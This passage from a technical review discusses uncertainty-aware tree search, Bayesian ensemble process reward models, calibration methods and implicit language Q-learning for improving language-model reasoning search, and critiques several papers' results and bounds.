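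Some of the gain may come from randomness alone. Random selection in their earlier study also kept more valid paths without estimating uncertainty, and the new experiments did not include it as a baseline. On MATH, where the value model was weaker, they call uncertainty ineffective and recommend improving the value model first. They also note that a confident prediction can be wrong.

### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

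Process reward models are less reliable on steps unlike their training data. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MATH in which a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct step scored 0.76. The paper estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same text several times while switching off a random part of the network. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would give 0.67 for the wrong step and 0.73 for the correct one, so the search would select the correct step.

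The method uses uncertainty to decide which partial solutions to rescore, never to penalise them. It scores each partial solution seven times under different dropout settings and marks those with high variance as uncertain. An uncertain candidate gets further scoring passes if its average plus a bonus comes close to the best score among the reliable candidates. The method then assigns new steps to each candidate in proportion to exp(average / 0.2). Extra passes make the average over dropout settings more precise, but if a wrong step's average is too high, the search will still favour it.

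The paper's theory has the same limitation. Suppose that a fraction ε of steps includes an unfamiliar candidate, that the search then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The loss over T steps is then at least T · ε · ρ · Δ, which grows linearly. With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, ten steps cost 10 percentage points. For the uncertainty-aware rule, Song and colleagues prove that

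loss ≤ 2ε · Σ √(2 ln t / K_t) + a constant,

where K_t is the number of scoring passes at step t. If K_t grows in proportion to t, the bound grows more slowly than T, roughly as √(T · ln T).

This sublinear bound assumes that the average over passes is correct, so it excludes the errors that more passes can't fix. The theorem also gives every candidate at a given step the same bonus, so the rule just picks the candidate with the highest average. The bound is not very informative for solutions of ordinary length. With ε = 0.2 and K_t = t, it allows a loss of 2.8 over ten steps, when the largest possible loss is 1.

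The experimental results are more encouraging. The experiments cover five base models and three process reward models on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Each number below is an average over all 15 pairings of base model and reward model and seven values of N from 4 to 256. DORA, the strongest baseline, spreads its budget over distinct lines of reasoning. The adaptive version of the new method uses a small trained network to set its budgets and thresholds.

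| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware, adaptive | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.7% for the adaptive version on MATH-500, but its individual results average 72.4%. The comparison accounts for the time taken by extra scoring. Generating one step took 571 milliseconds and one scoring pass took 32, so seven passes take about 40% as long as a new step, and the baselines could use that time to generate more candidates. The method therefore passes the equal-budget test on average. Averages over N can't show whether it passes the no-decline test, because a gain at small N can offset a fall at large N.

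Removing the uncertainty estimate lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.7% to 85.6% for one pairing and from 64.5% to 57.7% for another. However, the version without the estimate scored each candidate only once, so the comparison does not separate the effect of using the uncertainty from the effect of averaging several scores.

The individual results also show that the success of pruning depends heavily on the scorer. On MATH-500, best-of-N beat beam search for four of the five base models with Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, but beam search won for four of the five with a newer one from Qwen.

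### BayesianPRM

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty pessimistically. It divides a process reward model's error into two parts. The first is error in predicting how often the language model that produced the training labels would finish a solution correctly. The second arises when the language model used in the search is weaker than the labelling model. If the labelling model finishes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and the search model 50%, a reward model that perfectly predicts the labelling model's success rate still overestimates the search model's by 30 percentage points.

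Their method, BayesianPRM, puts 20 small scoring heads on one shared network. A further small network estimates how reliable each head is for the text in question and gives it a weight α_m. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores:

new weight ∝ α_m · exp(−r_m / β),

where r_m is the head's score and β is 0.05. This is the adversary's distribution from the ensemble formula of Hahami and colleagues. If two equally trusted heads give 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.81 instead of 0.85, and if they give 0.9 and 0.5, it is almost exactly 0.5. An overestimate that all 20 heads share remains.

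The tests used picture-based questions from four benchmarks. InternVL3 8B generated 16 answers to each question, and the answer with the highest average step score was selected.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 51.8% |
| Majority vote | 54.3% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 55.0% |
| Plain average of the 20 heads | 55.4% |
| Weighted by reliability, no pessimism | 55.7% |
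| Weighted by reliability, with pessimism | 56.5% |

This comparison isolates the effect of pessimism in a recent ensemble, which few experiments do. Pessimism added 0.8 points on average and improved results on all four benchmarks. The gain is small relative to the variation between training runs, which was typically 0.5 to 1.1 points on a single benchmark. The best β also differed between benchmarks, and less caution worked better on one of them. The heads add only 0.5% to the model's parameters.

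Qiao and colleagues did not test tree search or any N above 16. Their results therefore support pessimism for choosing among finished solutions, but provide no evidence about pruning or the effect of a larger budget.

### Calibrating process reward models

A process reward model is calibrated if partial solutions that it scores at 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. Methods for correcting scores that are too high include temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to success rates. Neither can rank a lower-scored step above a higher-scored one, so neither corrects a wrong choice between two steps. They can, however, change the order of whole solutions that are ranked by their average step score.

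Quantile regression can change the order. In QR-PRM, Park and colleagues (2026) complete partial solutions with the language model that the search will use, then fine-tune the reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, and they use it to decide how many answers to sample. Sampling continues until the chance of at least one correct answer should reach a target C, which takes

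N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − estimate)

samples, up to a maximum. For a target of 95%, an estimate of 0.3 calls for 9 samples and a cautious 0.1 calls for 29. Pessimism about a problem thus leads to more search. This is sensible if the final choice is reliable, but it increases exposure to errors if the same flawed scorer makes that choice.

Qiao and colleagues compared methods that used the same held-out data for calibration. When choosing among 16 answers, BayesianPRM reached 56.8%, QR-PRM 56.0%, isotonic regression 55.1% and temperature scaling 54.5%. An uncalibrated model trained on all the data reached 55.0%, so the simple corrections, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, brought almost no benefit.

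### Implicit language Q-learning

Training can also make the values cautious before decoding starts. Snell and colleagues (2022) did this with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed log of text with rewards, such as past dialogues. ILQL adds two outputs to a language model. Q(s, a) estimates the future reward after adding token a to text s, and V(s) estimates the value of s.

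Ordinary Q-learning would base its targets on the highest Q over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never follow the current text in the log. ILQL trains V only on logged tokens, using a squared error that gives weight τ to underestimates and 1 − τ to overestimates. If two equally common tokens have Q-values of 0 and 1, V settles at τ, so τ = 0.5 gives the average and a τ near 1 brings V close to the Q-value of the best logged token. Another term, similar to the one in conservative Q-learning, lowers Q for tokens not in the log.

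When generating text, the program samples each token with

new probability ∝ base probability · exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where the base model has been fine-tuned on the same log. V is the same for every token, so only differences in Q matter. With β = 5, a token whose Q is 0.2 higher gains a factor of 2.7. No token is ever pruned, and the program needs neither a tree nor extra candidates. But this is the exponential rule of a KL penalty, which offers little protection against one extreme overestimate. ILQL therefore depends on training having kept the values of unfamiliar tokens low.

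Later work has used parts of this approach. VerifierQ (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) applies implicit and conservative Q-learning to models that score the steps of maths solutions. Q-SFT (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) turns Q-learning into a weighted form of ordinary fine-tuning, so that token probabilities serve as values.

Other methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, steer generation with learned values but without conservative training. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial solutions and repeatedly resamples them according to their predicted success. In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, it averaged 57.5%, compared with 56.2% for a majority vote over 25 plain samples and 58.7% for beam search ranked by predicted success. They did not test whether conservatively trained values would have prevented the declines they found in beam search.
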